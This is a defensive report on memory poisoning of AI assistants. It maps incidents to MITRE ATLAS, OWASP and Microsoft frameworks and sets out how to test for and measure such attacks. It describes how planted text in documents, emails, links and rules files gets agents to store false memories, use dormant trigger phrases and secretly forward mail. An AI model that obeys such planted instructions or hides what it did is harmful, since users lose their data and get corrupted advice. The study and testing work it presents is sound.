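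#### Did the assistant write the content or look it up?

Whether the assistant saved a memory separates memory poisoning from poisoned data sources. In the case study AML.CS0035, researchers at PromptArmor posted a malicious message in a public Slack channel. Slack AI indexed the channel and later retrieved the message when another user asked for an API key, a credential that software uses to identify itself. MITRE coded the indexing step as AML.T0070. Slack AI had found the message in a collection it searches and had not saved a memory of its own.

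AML.T0070 and AML.T0099 overlap. MITRE revised AML.T0099 in July 2026, and its definition now includes knowledge bases and search indexes. It is reasonable to use AML.T0070 if the system had indexed the content in advance and AML.T0099 if the agent called a tool to fetch it. If the agent used a tool to search an index, both codes fit.

MITRE also limits when AML.T0099 applies. Content that comes straight from the attacker's own website may instead fall under AML.T0078. If the tool itself is malicious and alters its results, the code is AML.T0110.002, a form of AI Agent Tool Poisoning.

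Training-data poisoning is easier to distinguish from memory poisoning because the content affects a model through training. In AML.CS0002, someone uploaded altered ransomware files to VirusTotal, and several security vendors began to classify them as that ransomware even though most wouldn't run. MITRE coded this as AML.T0020.

#### How did the content arrive?

AML.T0093, "Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application", applies when the attacker gets text into the victim's systems through something that accepts outside input. MITRE's examples include email, shared documents and service desks.

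The text may stay there for a long time and affect several people, which makes this technique look like memory poisoning. The difference is whether the lasting text is the attacker's original message or an entry the assistant wrote after reading it. If both exist, the report needs both codes, since deleting the memory entry would leave the original message in place.

#### Did the text wait for a later event?

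AML.T0094, "Delay Execution of LLM Instructions", applies when the attacker's text tells the model to wait for a trigger, such as a keyword or the user's next message. Rehberger's attack on Gemini waited for the user's reply, so it needs this code as well as the one for memory poisoning.

The Tallow note doesn't need it, because nothing in the attacker's text told the assistant to wait. The note takes effect three weeks later because the designer happens to ask a relevant question then.

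#### Did the attacker hide the changes?

AML.T0092, "Manipulate User LLM Chat History", covers deleting or editing messages, or creating new threads, to hide an attack. It differs in purpose from AML.T0080.001, in which the attacker adds text to a thread to change how the assistant behaves.

The case study AML.CS0036 includes both techniques and memory poisoning. Researchers at the security company Lumia showed how an attacker with access to a victim's computer could extract login tokens from the desktop apps for Claude, Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT. The attacker could then poison an ongoing thread (AML.T0080.001), plant a memory that carries over to new threads (AML.T0080.000) and edit the chat history to hide the evidence (AML.T0092). The tokens came from the computer's working memory, which is unrelated to what an assistant remembers about its user, so the word "memory" in a report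 isn't enough to justify the memory code.

An attacker may also delete a user's real memories, as Rehberger did in his ChatGPT tests. AML.T0080.000 seems the better code for this because its definition covers manipulating memory in general, whereas AML.T0092 concerns the record of the conversation.

### Memory files that also configure an agent

Some agents keep their memories and their standing instructions in similar files. OpenClaw, for instance, loads SOUL.md, AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md as plain text. A malicious line has much the same effect in any of them, but the files have different purposes.

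AML.T0081 covers changes to an agent's configuration files, including changes to its system prompt, knowledge sources and tool settings. According to MITRE, such changes outlast a single agent and affect every agent that shares the configuration. A line in a memory file that loads with every session could fit both this definition and the one for memory.

MITRE gives no rule for such cases. A workable one is to ask what the file is for and who made the change:

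| | The assistant made the change | A person or program edited the file |
|---|---|---|
| The file records what the assistant has learned | AML.T0080.000 | Both codes |
| The file sets rules for the agent | Both codes | AML.T0081 |

If a web page causes Claude Code to save a false note in its auto memory, AML.T0080.000 applies. If the page causes it to add the same line to a team's CLAUDE.md file, both AML.T0080.000 and AML.T0081 apply, because the assistant stored something its user did not authorize and the change affects everyone who uses the file. Only AML.T0081 applies to this step of the "devinism" skill, because the skill's installation script adds lines to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md directly.

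One of MITRE's own case studies, AML.CS0041, fits the bottom right of the table. In it, Pillar Security used invisible Unicode characters to hide instructions in rules files for the coding assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Developers could download these files from public repositories. MITRE coded the resulting change as AML.T0081.

AML.CS0051 is harder to classify. Researchers at HiddenLayer created a web page that caused OpenClaw to run a script, which planted instructions in the agent's future system prompts. The attack began with prompt injection, as many memory attacks do. But planting the instructions falls under AML.T0081 in the table, because a script made the lasting change and the system prompt sets the agent's rules.

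Investigators first check one user's stored entries if an incident is classified as memory poisoning, but they have to check every agent that loads the configuration file if it is classified as a configuration change.

### Coding Microsoft's link campaign

Microsoft's campaign, in which companies tried to plant promotional memories through pre-filled links, needs three codes:

1. The user clicks the link. This is T1204.001, ATT&CK's code for getting a user to open a malicious link. It has no "AML" prefix because it comes from the other catalogue.
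2. The link's prompt reaches the model, which follows it. This is AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection.
3. The assistant saves the company as a trusted source. This is AML.T0080.000.

Microsoft classifies the second step under the parent code, AML.T0051, which doesn't specify whether the injection is direct or indirect. The direct form, AML.T0051.000, seems to fit better because the attacker's words enter the chat as the user's own message rather than as part of a page the model reads. MITRE used the direct form in AML.CS0036, where the attacker sends prompts into the victim's conversations. The parent code is still a safe choice if the investigator doesn't know how the product handled the link.

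The three codes describe the full attack, but an incident may have stopped earlier. Suppose a company finds one of these links in an employee's inbox. If she never clicked it, none of the steps happened and the report should call it an attempt. If she clicked but closed the chat before submitting the prompt, only T1204.001 applies. The investigator needs to find the saved entry, or a record that the assistant saved it, to list AML.T0080.000 as a completed step.

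Using the memory code for the campaign as a whole is still reasonable, since it describes what the prompts were for.

### Coding the attack on ChatGPT's memories

MITRE's case study AML.CS0040 covers Rehberger's use of a shared Google document to plant false memories in ChatGPT. It has seven steps:

| Step | What happened | Tactic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rehberger wrote a prompt asking ChatGPT to remember a list of false facts | Resource Development | AML.T0065 |
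| 2 | He hid it in the document's header, in tiny type that matched the background | Defense Evasion | AML.T0068 |
| 3 | He shared the document with the victim, so ChatGPT could open it | Initial Access | AML.T0093 |
| 4 | The user referred to the document, and ChatGPT followed the prompt | Execution | AML.T0051.001 |
| 5 | ChatGPT saved the false facts | Persistence | AML.T0080.000 |
| 6 | The prompt stayed in the document, where it could reach other users and chats | Persistence | AML.T0093 |
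| 7 | The false memories could mislead or influence the victim | Impact | AML.T0048.003 |

AML.T0093 appears twice because the shared document gave the attacker initial access and then kept the prompt available. MITRE notes that this makes the source of the memories difficult to trace and remove.

Steps 5 and 6 are both classified as Persistence, but the attack persists in a different place in each. Deleting the false memories from ChatGPT addresses only step 5, so the attack could start over from step 4 if the user refers to the document again.

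Step 5 covers writing the poisoned memory. Retrieval has no step of its own and appears only in the description of step 5, where MITRE states that all future chats will use the poisoned memory. Step 7 covers use, but it describes harm that could happen. An incident report should therefore state which of the three stages (write, retrieval and use) the investigator confirmed, because the ATLAS codes alone don't show this.

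### Demonstrated or Realized?

MITRE grades the maturity of each technique and sub-technique as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. insidejob's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an unofficial copy of the entry, explains that Demonstrated means shown in research or controlled environments.

MITRE gives each of the three forms of AI Agent Tool Poisoning a different grade. It grades malicious code inside a tool as Realized, citing a fake package for the email service Postmark that sent copies of users' emails to an attacker. It grades malicious tool descriptions as Demonstrated, citing research by Invariant Labs. It grades tools that deliberately return malicious results as only Feasible.

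In the 2026.07 data, AML.T0080 and both of its sub-techniques were rated Demonstrated. The case studies that involve an assistant's memory were all classified as Exercises: Rehberger's attack, Lumia's work on desktop apps, and ZombieAgent, in which Radware planted memories that made ChatGPT collect sensitive information in later conversations. None of the case studies covered the campaign that Microsoft had reported more than five months earlier.

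There is a good argument for the Realized classification, because dozens of companies aimed the technique at real users with no researcher involved. MITRE's definition includes memories that promote a hidden agenda, and an undisclosed advertisement fits that description, even though the companies may not look like typical attackers.

ATLAS also counts some failed attacks as Incidents. In AML.CS0043, Check Point Research found malware containing a prompt injection meant to fool AI-based malware detectors, but the injection didn't work on the models Check Point tested. In AML.CS0047, someone added instructions to Amazon's Q coding extension that told an agent to delete files and cloud resources. According to Amazon, a syntax error prevented the code from running. MITRE nevertheless grades the technique "Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation" as Realized.

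The argument against rating memory poisoning above Demonstrated is that Microsoft counted attempts to write memories but did not confirm that any real user's assistant had stored one. If an assistant ignored the request, its memory did not change. On this view, the campaign shows only real use of malicious links and attempted prompt injection.

I would lean towards Realized if there were evidence of a stored memory, but that requirement is hard to apply consistently given how MITRE treats other failed attacks.

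 A confirmed false memory in a real user's account would settle the question.

An attack graded Demonstrated may still have been tried outside a laboratory, so whichever grade MITRE chooses, a risk assessment should cite the grade and the field evidence separately. The grade also doesn't measure severity. PromptRiskDB, another unofficial copy, displays a priority score of 83 for AML.T0080, but MITRE's own entry has no such score.

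### Checking the current release

MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so an investigator should check the newest release before choosing codes or quoting a grade. The version number is a better guide to how recent a release is than the date at the top of the data file. Release 2026.07 is dated 27 May 2026 there, but it contains entries that MITRE changed on 31 July.

MITRE can change a technique's definition without changing its ID. *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, a page in MITRE's D3FEND catalogue of defences, has an apparently older definition of AML.T0099 that covers malicious content placed on a victim's system. The July 2026 definition also includes connected sources and third-party data services. Anyone comparing incidents from before and after the change may need to reclassify the older ones.

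### What MITRE recommends in Memory Hardening

MITRE's mitigation for stored memory is AML.M0031, "Memory Hardening". It dates from 29 October 2025, and MITRE last changed it on 31 July 2026. It covers saved preferences, conversation summaries, stored chat history and the records of past tasks that agents manage themselves. MITRE recommends four groups of controls:

- **Access:** authenticate every memory operation, and limit it to the right user, organization, agent and session.
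- **Policy:** limit the size of the memory and how often it can change, check its integrity, and set rules for keeping and deleting entries.
- **Provenance:** record the source of every update, keep known good versions, and quarantine or roll back suspicious entries.
- **Monitoring:** audit security-relevant reads and writes, and watch for unusually frequent updates or repeated updates that the agent writes itself.

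MITRE treats content filters, which check text during an interaction, as a separate mitigation (AML.M0020). It warns that they can't replace memory hardening, which controls stored entries from creation to deletion.

The entry lists two open-source tools that implement such controls: Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and OWASP's Agent Memory Guard. OWASP is a software security non-profit that has its own category for this attack. MITRE includes no measurements of how well the controls work.

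### Where the entry is thin

The definition of AML.T0080.000 describes a memory that belongs to one user, so it fits ChatGPT or Claude better than a help-desk agent that learns from everyone's requests. It is still the closest code for an attack like MINJA, which poisons a shared memory through ordinary questions. In that case, the incident report should add that the memory was shared and list who could have received the false entry. MITRE discusses shared exposure under "Thread", but not under "Memory".

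The definition also assumes that people control memory through normal conversation, but many assistants now also write memories without a request. The description of the defence, Memory Hardening, mentions both agent-managed records and updates that agents write themselves. The description of the attack doesn't yet cover these updates, so for now an investigator has to explain in prose what triggered the write.

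Detection is the largest gap. D3FEND connects attacks to defences through artifacts, which are things a defender can observe, such as files, processes or network traffic. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, the D3FEND page for AML.T0080, listed no artifacts as of 25 August 2026, so it did not link the attack to any particular log or alert.

ATLAS has a general mitigation for logging, AML.M0024, in which MITRE recommends recording a model's inputs and outputs, along with an agent's intermediate steps, data access and tool use. For a memory attack, the useful record would link each saved entry to the conversation, document or tool result that led to it, but an organization would have to specify that record itself.

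## Comparing how other frameworks classify it

An ATLAS code describes what an attacker did. Other organizations classify different things, so each gives the same false memory a different label. OWASP, the software security non-profit, lists risks that come from an application's design and exist before anyone attacks it. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, lists the ways a system can fail. All three have an entry with "memory" in its name, but the entries differ in scope.

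### OWASP's two lists

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide for people who build and defend agents, lists Memory Poisoning (T1) as the first of 17 threats. It means putting malicious or false data into an agent's short-term or long-term memory. Short-term memory lasts for one session and includes the steps the agent has taken so far. ATLAS's Memory sub-technique (AML.T0080.000) covers only changes that last into future sessions.

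Reviewers find the relevant threats by answering questions about the agent's design. If the agent relies on stored memory to make decisions, they include memory poisoning (T1), even if nobody has ever tried it against that product.

OWASP illustrates T1 with four scenarios:

- An attacker keeps repeating a false pricing rule to a travel agent until it books chartered flights as free.
- An attacker splits a conversation over several sessions, so that the agent never remembers enough to recognize an attempt to gain administrator rights.
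- An attacker gradually changes a security system's memory until it treats malicious activity as normal.
- An attacker puts a false refund policy into a memory that several customer-service agents share.

The second scenario differs from everything ATLAS lists under Memory because the attacker exploits what the agent forgets and doesn't need to plant a false entry. The fourth involves shared memory, which MITRE's definition leaves out.

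The guide is less clear about document collections. OWASP's description of T1 mentions corrupted knowledge bases, but OWASP covers the details of retrieval-augmented generation in an older category, LLM08:2025, "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses". That category covers databases that search by meaning, which many memory systems also use. A reviewer can use T1 for a store that the agent writes to and LLM08 for one that people maintain.

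T1 also overlaps with T5, "Cascading Hallucination Attacks", in which an agent reinforces false information through its memory, its tools or other agents. In one T5 scenario, which also fits the definition of T1, an attacker inserts false product details into a sales assistant's responses, and the details build up in its long-term memory. T5 is most useful as a second label when one false entry has produced others, as when the designer's assistant stores its own recommendation of Tallow.

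OWASP's other list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, has a broader entry, ASI06, "Memory & Context Poisoning". In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), the entry's co-lead says the core issue arises when an agent carries untrusted input forward instead of only processing it. An early public draft, *ASI06*, counts the model's context window as a memory system, which helps explain the entry's breadth.

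Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes ASI06 as the poisoning of document stores, memory or context windows, with effects that can spread across sessions or agents. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* also includes long-term drift, in which many small false entries add up. The company places the attacks on Gemini's memory in this category, along with leaks between customers who share a searchable store.

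Two companies could both report ASI06, one because of a false preference saved in an employee's assistant and the other because of a doctored manual, even though the first has to inspect the assistant's saved entries and the second has to correct the manual.

### Microsoft's failure modes

Microsoft published the first version of *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, in April 2025. It classifies failures as security or safety failures, and as novel or existing. A security failure is a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity, while a safety failure affects the responsible use of AI and typically harms users or society. Novel failures occur only in agents, while existing ones also occur in other AI systems.

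This scheme classifies memory poisoning as an existing security failure. Bryan and colleagues define it as adding content, most notably malicious instructions, to a system's memory, so that the agent processes that content each time it recalls it. They expect agents to make the problem more common, because memory is central to most agent designs, and more damaging, because agents act with less supervision.

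Microsoft lists two related failures separately from memory poisoning: cross-domain prompt injection (XPIA), its name for indirect prompt injection, and targeted knowledge base poisoning. In its example of the latter, an employee adds glowing feedback about himself to a store that an agent consults when writing performance reviews. ATLAS makes a similar division, but Microsoft's definition of memory poisoning refers to the system's memory rather than one user's, so it covers shared memory without further explanation.

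In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) announced version 2.0 of the taxonomy, which adds seven failure modes. One is session context contamination, in which an attacker introduces data early in a session that biases the agent's later reasoning without any single step triggering a safety control. This failure mode is the closest match for ATLAS's Thread sub-technique.

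The new version draws on twelve months of red-team tests against deployed agents. Testers encountered memory poisoning at "high frequency", often together with XPIA, but Microsoft gives no counts. Because Microsoft's own testers carried out the attacks, the results are evidence that deployed agents have the weakness but not that criminals exploit it.

The four main entries compare as follows:

| Where the false content is | ATLAS: Memory | OWASP: T1 | OWASP: ASI06 | Microsoft: memory poisoning |
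|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user's stored memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A memory shared by users or agents | Closest code, but not in the definition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The context of the current session | No; see Thread | Yes | Yes | No; see session context contamination |
| Documents that the system searches | No; see RAG Poisoning | Partly; see LLM08 | Yes | No; see targeted knowledge base poisoning |

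### Microsoft's experiment with an email assistant

The 2025 taxonomy includes an experiment led by Giorgio Severi, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). The researchers built an email assistant on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. It could respond to an email, ignore it or notify the user. It had separate memories for facts, past events and procedures, and tools to read and write them. It decided for itself what to store.

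The researchers first sent the assistant one poisoned email telling it to forward messages about the company's code and APIs, the interfaces through which programs communicate, to an outside address. They then sent 30 ordinary test emails, ten for each of the three actions. The ten that called for a response all concerned internal code and APIs, so the planted instruction should affect them.

The attack succeeded in four of ten cases. In the other six, the assistant had stored the instruction but responded without checking its memory. The researchers then changed the system prompt to encourage the assistant to search its memory before responding to any email and to save new information relevant to the user's work. The success rate rose to over 80%.

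An ATLAS record would contain the same codes for both versions of the assistant, because the attacker did the same thing each time. A failure analysis also has to explain why the second version did so much worse. The cause was a design choice that would normally count as an improvement, and a team that wants its assistant to make better use of memory could make the same choice without realizing that it affects security.

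The team might also not notice the attack, because the poisoned assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly. With the simplest wording of the attack, it often mentioned the forwarding in its response, which made the attack easy to spot, but with a different wording it replied normally to the sender and then forwarded the thread separately.

The percentages are a weak guide to how today's products would perform. Ten relevant emails are a small sample, and the model is old. The poisoned email also arrived before all the others, so it faced little competition from other entries in memory. Such competition lowered retrieval in Yang and colleagues' tests. The finding that more frequent memory checks helped the attacker is more likely to apply to current products, because a planted entry can't affect a response unless the assistant recalls it.

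### ATT&CK and NIST

MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, now covers some attacks on AI. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announces AI-focused techniques in version 20, released on 13 October 2026. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study aid that reproduces the new version, lists two of them under the Execution tactic, T1698 (Indirect Prompt Injection) and T1699 (Direct Prompt Injection). In ATLAS, these are two forms of one technique, AML.T0051.

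ATT&CK has no obvious technique for a poisoned memory. Rees lists 22 techniques under Persistence, the tactic that ATLAS uses for memory poisoning, and none of their names refers to an assistant's memory. A definition or sub-technique could still cover it, so confirming a gap would require checking MITRE's full text. Judging by the technique names, a company that uses only ATT&CK can record how the attacker influenced the model but not what stayed in the assistant's memory afterwards.

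The 2026.07 release of ATLAS predates the ATT&CK techniques T1698 and T1699, so anyone who relies on its links between the catalogues could miss them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2. OWASP recommends the 2023 edition for general threats that aren't specific to agents, but this doesn't make any NIST category equivalent to T1. An investigator who needs a NIST label should take it from the definitions in the current edition.

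NIST's website also hosts *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by a co-lead of OWASP's agentic Top 10. Hosting the slides doesn't make OWASP's categories NIST standards.

### Security vulnerability or safety issue?

When Johann Rehberger reported in 2024 that a document could plant false memories in ChatGPT, OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue". Such a label can determine which team handles a report and whether customers hear about a fix.

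There is a reasonable case for calling it a safety issue. ChatGPT's memory tool worked as designed, saving the text when the model called it. The model was wrong to treat the text as worth saving, and such decisions vary from one attempt to the next. A vendor can train a model to make this mistake less often but may be unable to rule it out. The user could also see a notice and delete the entry.

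Memory poisoning can be called a security vulnerability because someone with no right to edit the user's stored memory changes it. By the definition that Bryan and colleagues use, that is a loss of integrity and therefore a security failure. The surrounding software also contributes by letting the model write to memory after reading a stranger's text, without an independent check. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) recommends that deterministic systems control access to memory, on the grounds that instructions to a model are not a reliable security boundary.

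The case for calling memory poisoning a security issue is stronger when an outsider caused the assistant to write the memory. The model's unpredictability makes the flaw harder to fix and the fix harder to verify, but the user's saved memory has still been changed. "Safety issue" is a better description when an assistant misunderstands its user. Bryan and colleagues also classify hallucinations and misinterpreted instructions as safety failures.

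Some vendors and researchers now treat planted memories as vulnerabilities. Microsoft's Security Response Center handled cases from Rehberger, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which researchers and the vendor agree on when to publish. Microsoft credits Rehberger with finding the issue first. OWASP describes Cisco research on MemoryTrap, a flaw in Claude Code that could turn a routine developer workflow into persistent prompt injection. The ASI06 co-lead, who worked on that research, calls the flaw a vulnerability.

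OpenAI's 2024 label doesn't show how the company would handle a similar report today, and it has since fixed the ZombieAgent attack.

#### What to put in a report

A report to a vendor should go through the security channel if an outsider's text caused the memory write. It should identify the missing control as well as the bad output. "An email from an unknown sender changed the user's saved payment contact without her approval" describes a boundary that the product failed to enforce, while "The assistant saved a false fact" sounds like a model error. It also helps to demonstrate that the saved entry affects a later session.

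#### Why a fix may have no identifier

Security teams usually track flaws by CVE number, a public identifier for a particular flaw in a particular product. Flaws in agent software also receive CVE numbers. Microsoft cites CVE-2026-25253, a flaw in OpenClaw that lets an attacker run code after one click, and counts 99 CVEs published in 2025 for software related to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools.

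Microsoft mentions no CVE for the memory cases it handled with Rehberger, Måløy and Zror, so a customer who searches only for CVE numbers may miss a known memory attack.

An ATLAS code can't replace a CVE number, because it identifies an attack method and not the affected product or version. If a case has no CVE, the incident record should include the vendor's case number, the product and the date of the last successful test. The date matters because a vendor can change a hosted assistant without customers installing anything.

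### One incident under each framework

Suppose a building firm's AI assistant opens an email that appears to come from a timber supplier. The email contains hidden instructions to save a new payment contact, and the assistant follows them. Two weeks later the bookkeeper asks the assistant to send the supplier's payment details for confirmation, and the assistant sends them to the attacker.

| Framework | What it classifies | Entry for this incident | Best use |
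|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | The attacker's steps | AML.T0093, AML.T0051.001 and AML.T0080.000 | Incident records |
| ATT&CK v20 | The attacker's steps | T1698; no Persistence technique named for AI memory | Ordinary steps in the same incident |
| OWASP's threat guide | Threats that follow from the agent's design | T1, Memory Poisoning | Design review |
| OWASP's agentic Top 10 | The application's main risks | ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning | Risk registers |
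| Microsoft's taxonomy | How the system failed | Memory poisoning, through XPIA | Design review and analysis of causes |

If the email had stated the false contact as a plain fact, AML.T0051.001, T1698 and XPIA would no longer apply, but the frameworks' memory entries would still apply.

ATLAS suits the incident record because it separates the email, the injection and the stored entry. The record can also include ATT&CK codes for any conventional steps.

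OWASP's threat guide is a good starting point for a design review because its questions can be used before any incident has happened and it lists mitigations beside each threat. The reviewer can then go through Microsoft's failure modes and, as Microsoft suggests, ask whether each could occur in the system, under what conditions, and which control would detect or prevent it. This step helps catch session contamination and poisoned document stores, which OWASP partly merges with stored memory under T1.

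ASI06 suits a risk register, where one broad entry can have one owner and one budget. The entry should still list the stores it covers, which for the building firm are the assistant's saved contacts, any memory it shares with other agents and the supplier files it searches.

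## Testing whether an assistant can be poisoned

A design review can identify memory poisoning as a threat, but only a test shows whether an attack works against a particular assistant, and how often. Researchers published several such tests in 2026. The best-known success rates are as high as 99.8%, but in some of the same experiments the complete attack worked only a few percent of the time, mostly because the rates measure different things.

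### Running a test

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a web page could plant the false Tallow preference in an assistant like the designer's. The test has six steps:

1. **Fix what the attacker can do.** Before the first run, write down which input the attacker controls, what they know about the product and how many attempts they get. Here they control one web page, know nothing about the user's memories and take no part in later chats.
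2. **Start from a realistic memory.** Fill the test accounts with the preferences, projects and old conversations that a real user would have. Save a copy, so that every trial starts from the same state.
3. **Expose the assistant once.** Give it an ordinary task that involves the planted text, such as summarizing the page. Don't ask it to remember anything, because that would do the attacker's work.
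4. **Check the memory.** Compare the stored entries with the saved copy, and look for the meaning rather than the exact words. If a background process writes memories, wait until it has run.
5. **Open new sessions with ordinary requests.** Some should concern the subject of the planted entry and some should not. Remove the original page, email or file first, since an assistant that reads it again is facing a new injection.
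6. **Score write, retrieval and use separately.** Record a result for each stage of every trial, so that the figures show where failed attacks stopped.

The tester should also make the same requests from accounts that never saw the page. If the assistant recommends Tallow to one in ten of these accounts, those recommendations aren't successes for the attacker.

Some hosted products don't show which memories they retrieved. A tester can still measure memory writes and changed answers, but can't tell whether an entry that had no effect on the answer was missed by the search or retrieved and not used by the model.

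*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces WhisperBench, a benchmark that carries out most of these steps for email. A real mail server delivers one hostile message among harmless ones, the agent processes the inbox, and a related request follows in a new session. The researchers also score whether the user could have noticed the attack. An attack counts as complete only if the agent stores the false memory, gives no sign of it in its visible response and later acts on it.

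Each case runs in two modes. In the foreground, the user asks the agent to check the inbox and reads the reply. In the background, a schedule starts the same task, and the user may see nothing unless the agent decides to send a notification. A product with both modes needs both tests because the results can differ greatly.

### Why one success rate is misleading

Suppose the tester runs 100 trials. The assistant stores the Tallow preference in 90 of them. A later session recalls it in 45 of those 90, and the assistant recommends Tallow in 27 of those 45. The rates for the three stages are 90%, 50% and 60%, and the rate for the whole attack is their product:

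0.90 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.27

A report could accurately quote 90%, 60% or 27% from this one test, but it should give all three because they point to different fixes. A write rate of 90% suggests a need for better control over what the assistant saves, while a use rate of 60% suggests that the model relies too readily on its memories. The rates can be multiplied only if each is measured on the trials that passed the previous stage.

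These rates are easy to confuse, even in published work. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, May 2026) described "sleeper memory poisoning", in which a document plants a false memory about the person who opens it. GPT-5.5 stored the memory in up to 99.8% of cases. The paper's other prominent figure, 60–89%, is the share of recalled memories that changed an agent's actions. The introduction calls this a retrieval rate, but the results table gives retrieval as 94–98% for the same requests. The complete attack on agents succeeded in 3.0% to 66.0% of cases, depending on the model, when requests were on the same subject as the planted memory.

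The abbreviation AUR also has more than one meaning. Pulipaka and colleagues use it for the share of recalled memories that affect behaviour. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) uses it for success at all three stages. In the illustrative test above, the first definition gives 60% and the second gives 27%.

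### What a test with no successes proves

If the tester runs 100 trials and none succeeds, the true rate could still be about 3%. Let p be the true success rate. If the trials are independent, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.03

A 3% success rate matters if the attacker can keep trying, because 23 independent attempts would give them an even chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the bound below 1%, the tester needs 299 trials without a success.

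Independent test runs are hard to achieve. A hundred runs of one page against one account may all fail for the same reason, such as a clumsy phrase, so they provide less information than a hundred runs with different pages, users and requests.

The bound also applies only to the attack the tester tried. Zhang and colleagues tested five hand-written styles of attack on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 56 cases for each style in each mode. Neither model stored any false memories. Taken alone, 56 failed attempts with one style would put the upper bound at about 5%. The researchers then used MemGhost, an attack generator they had trained, on the same 56 cases. GPT-5.4 stored the memory in 96.4% of background runs, and the complete attack succeeded in 87.5%.

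Pulipaka and colleagues found a similar gap between a simple attack, a fake user review attached to a document, and a stronger one. GPT-5.5 stored the planted preference or belief in 4.2% of cases with the fake review and in 99.8% with the stronger attack. A company that tries a few obvious injections by hand and finds nothing therefore still knows very little about whether a determined attacker would succeed.

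A stronger attack can change how memory systems rank on safety. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues had a second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, improve the planted text using feedback from practice runs against each memory system. With the original text, agents using the memory system Letta carried out the attacker's aim in 15.30% of later sessions, a lower rate than with A-MEM or Memora. With the improved text, Letta's rate was 46.26%, the highest of the five systems. Graphiti's rose only from 7.76% to 9.31%.

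### How often assistants store planted text

The sleeper experiment is the largest of these tests at the write stage. Pulipaka and colleagues paired 700 documents with false memories. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court cases, computer code and emails. In 500 pairs the false memory was a preference, belief or personal detail, and in the other 200 it was meant to change what an agent does. The attacker could alter the document but could not see the model's instructions, the memory store or the later conversation.

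The researchers then tested retrieval and use in new sessions with 400 of the memories. They put the planted entries in memory themselves, so that even models that rarely stored them could be tested on enough entries to give a usable result. A separate model chose which memories to recall. The table's retrieval and use figures are for requests on the same subject as the planted entry.

| Model | Preferences and beliefs: stored | Recalled | Used, once recalled | Agent actions: stored | Recalled | Used, once recalled |
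|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 94% | 42% | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90% | 83% | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 91% | 78% | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 95% | 85% | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

Sonnet 4.6 resisted poisoning mainly at the write stage. It stored 6.5% of the memories meant to change an agent's actions, and it often told the user that the document contained a suspicious instruction. But it acted on such memories 60% of the time once they were in its context. If an entry reached the store by another route, such as a prompt that the user pasted, the model's caution about documents might not help much.

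The GPT models usually ignored a failed injection without mentioning it. A tester who reads only the visible replies can't tell whether an assistant noticed the attack and said nothing, or saved the memory.

#### The product around the model

These write rates depend on the setup as well as the model. Pulipaka and colleagues imitated each product's system prompt, memory tool and way of presenting documents. When they put GPT-5.5 into the setups modelled on Claude and Gemini, its write rate fell. They based some of the system prompts on leaked copies, which may differ from those in use.

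Write rates were also generally lower when a separate program managed the memory. For GPT-5.5, they fell from 99.8% to 75.0% for preferences and beliefs, and from 91.5% to 46.5% for agent actions. The program saw the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document, so the false claim had to appear in the reply before the program could save it.

How often the planted memory was stored depended heavily on the model inside that program. The researchers gave the same conversations to five small models, with 420 samples for each. Claude Haiku 4.5 stored the planted memory in 24.3% of its samples, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest rate of the five, at 63.8%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was also the default in the main experiment, so a stricter program would probably have produced lower figures.

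Finally, the researchers tried the attack on real websites. The false memory appeared in 24 of 25 cases each on ChatGPT and Claude, and in 22 of 25 on Kimi. They chose these cases from attacks that had already succeeded in the simulation, so the results show that successful attacks carry over to the products, but they don't give the success rate for a new attack.

#### Memory systems that choose what to keep

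Many memory systems extract a few facts from a conversation, drop the rest and rewrite what remains, which could remove an attacker's text by accident. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, set out to get past this filter. (A benchmark from July 2026 has the same name but is unrelated.)

In this attack, the attacker picks a trigger phrase and links it to the false content closely enough that the memory system tends to keep the two together. The memory entry is meant to stay dormant until a request contains the phrase. The attacker can plant the entry by chatting with an agent whose memory several people share, or through a document that the victim's agent reads. The attacker can't edit the memory store but uses their own text-matching model to prepare the phrase.

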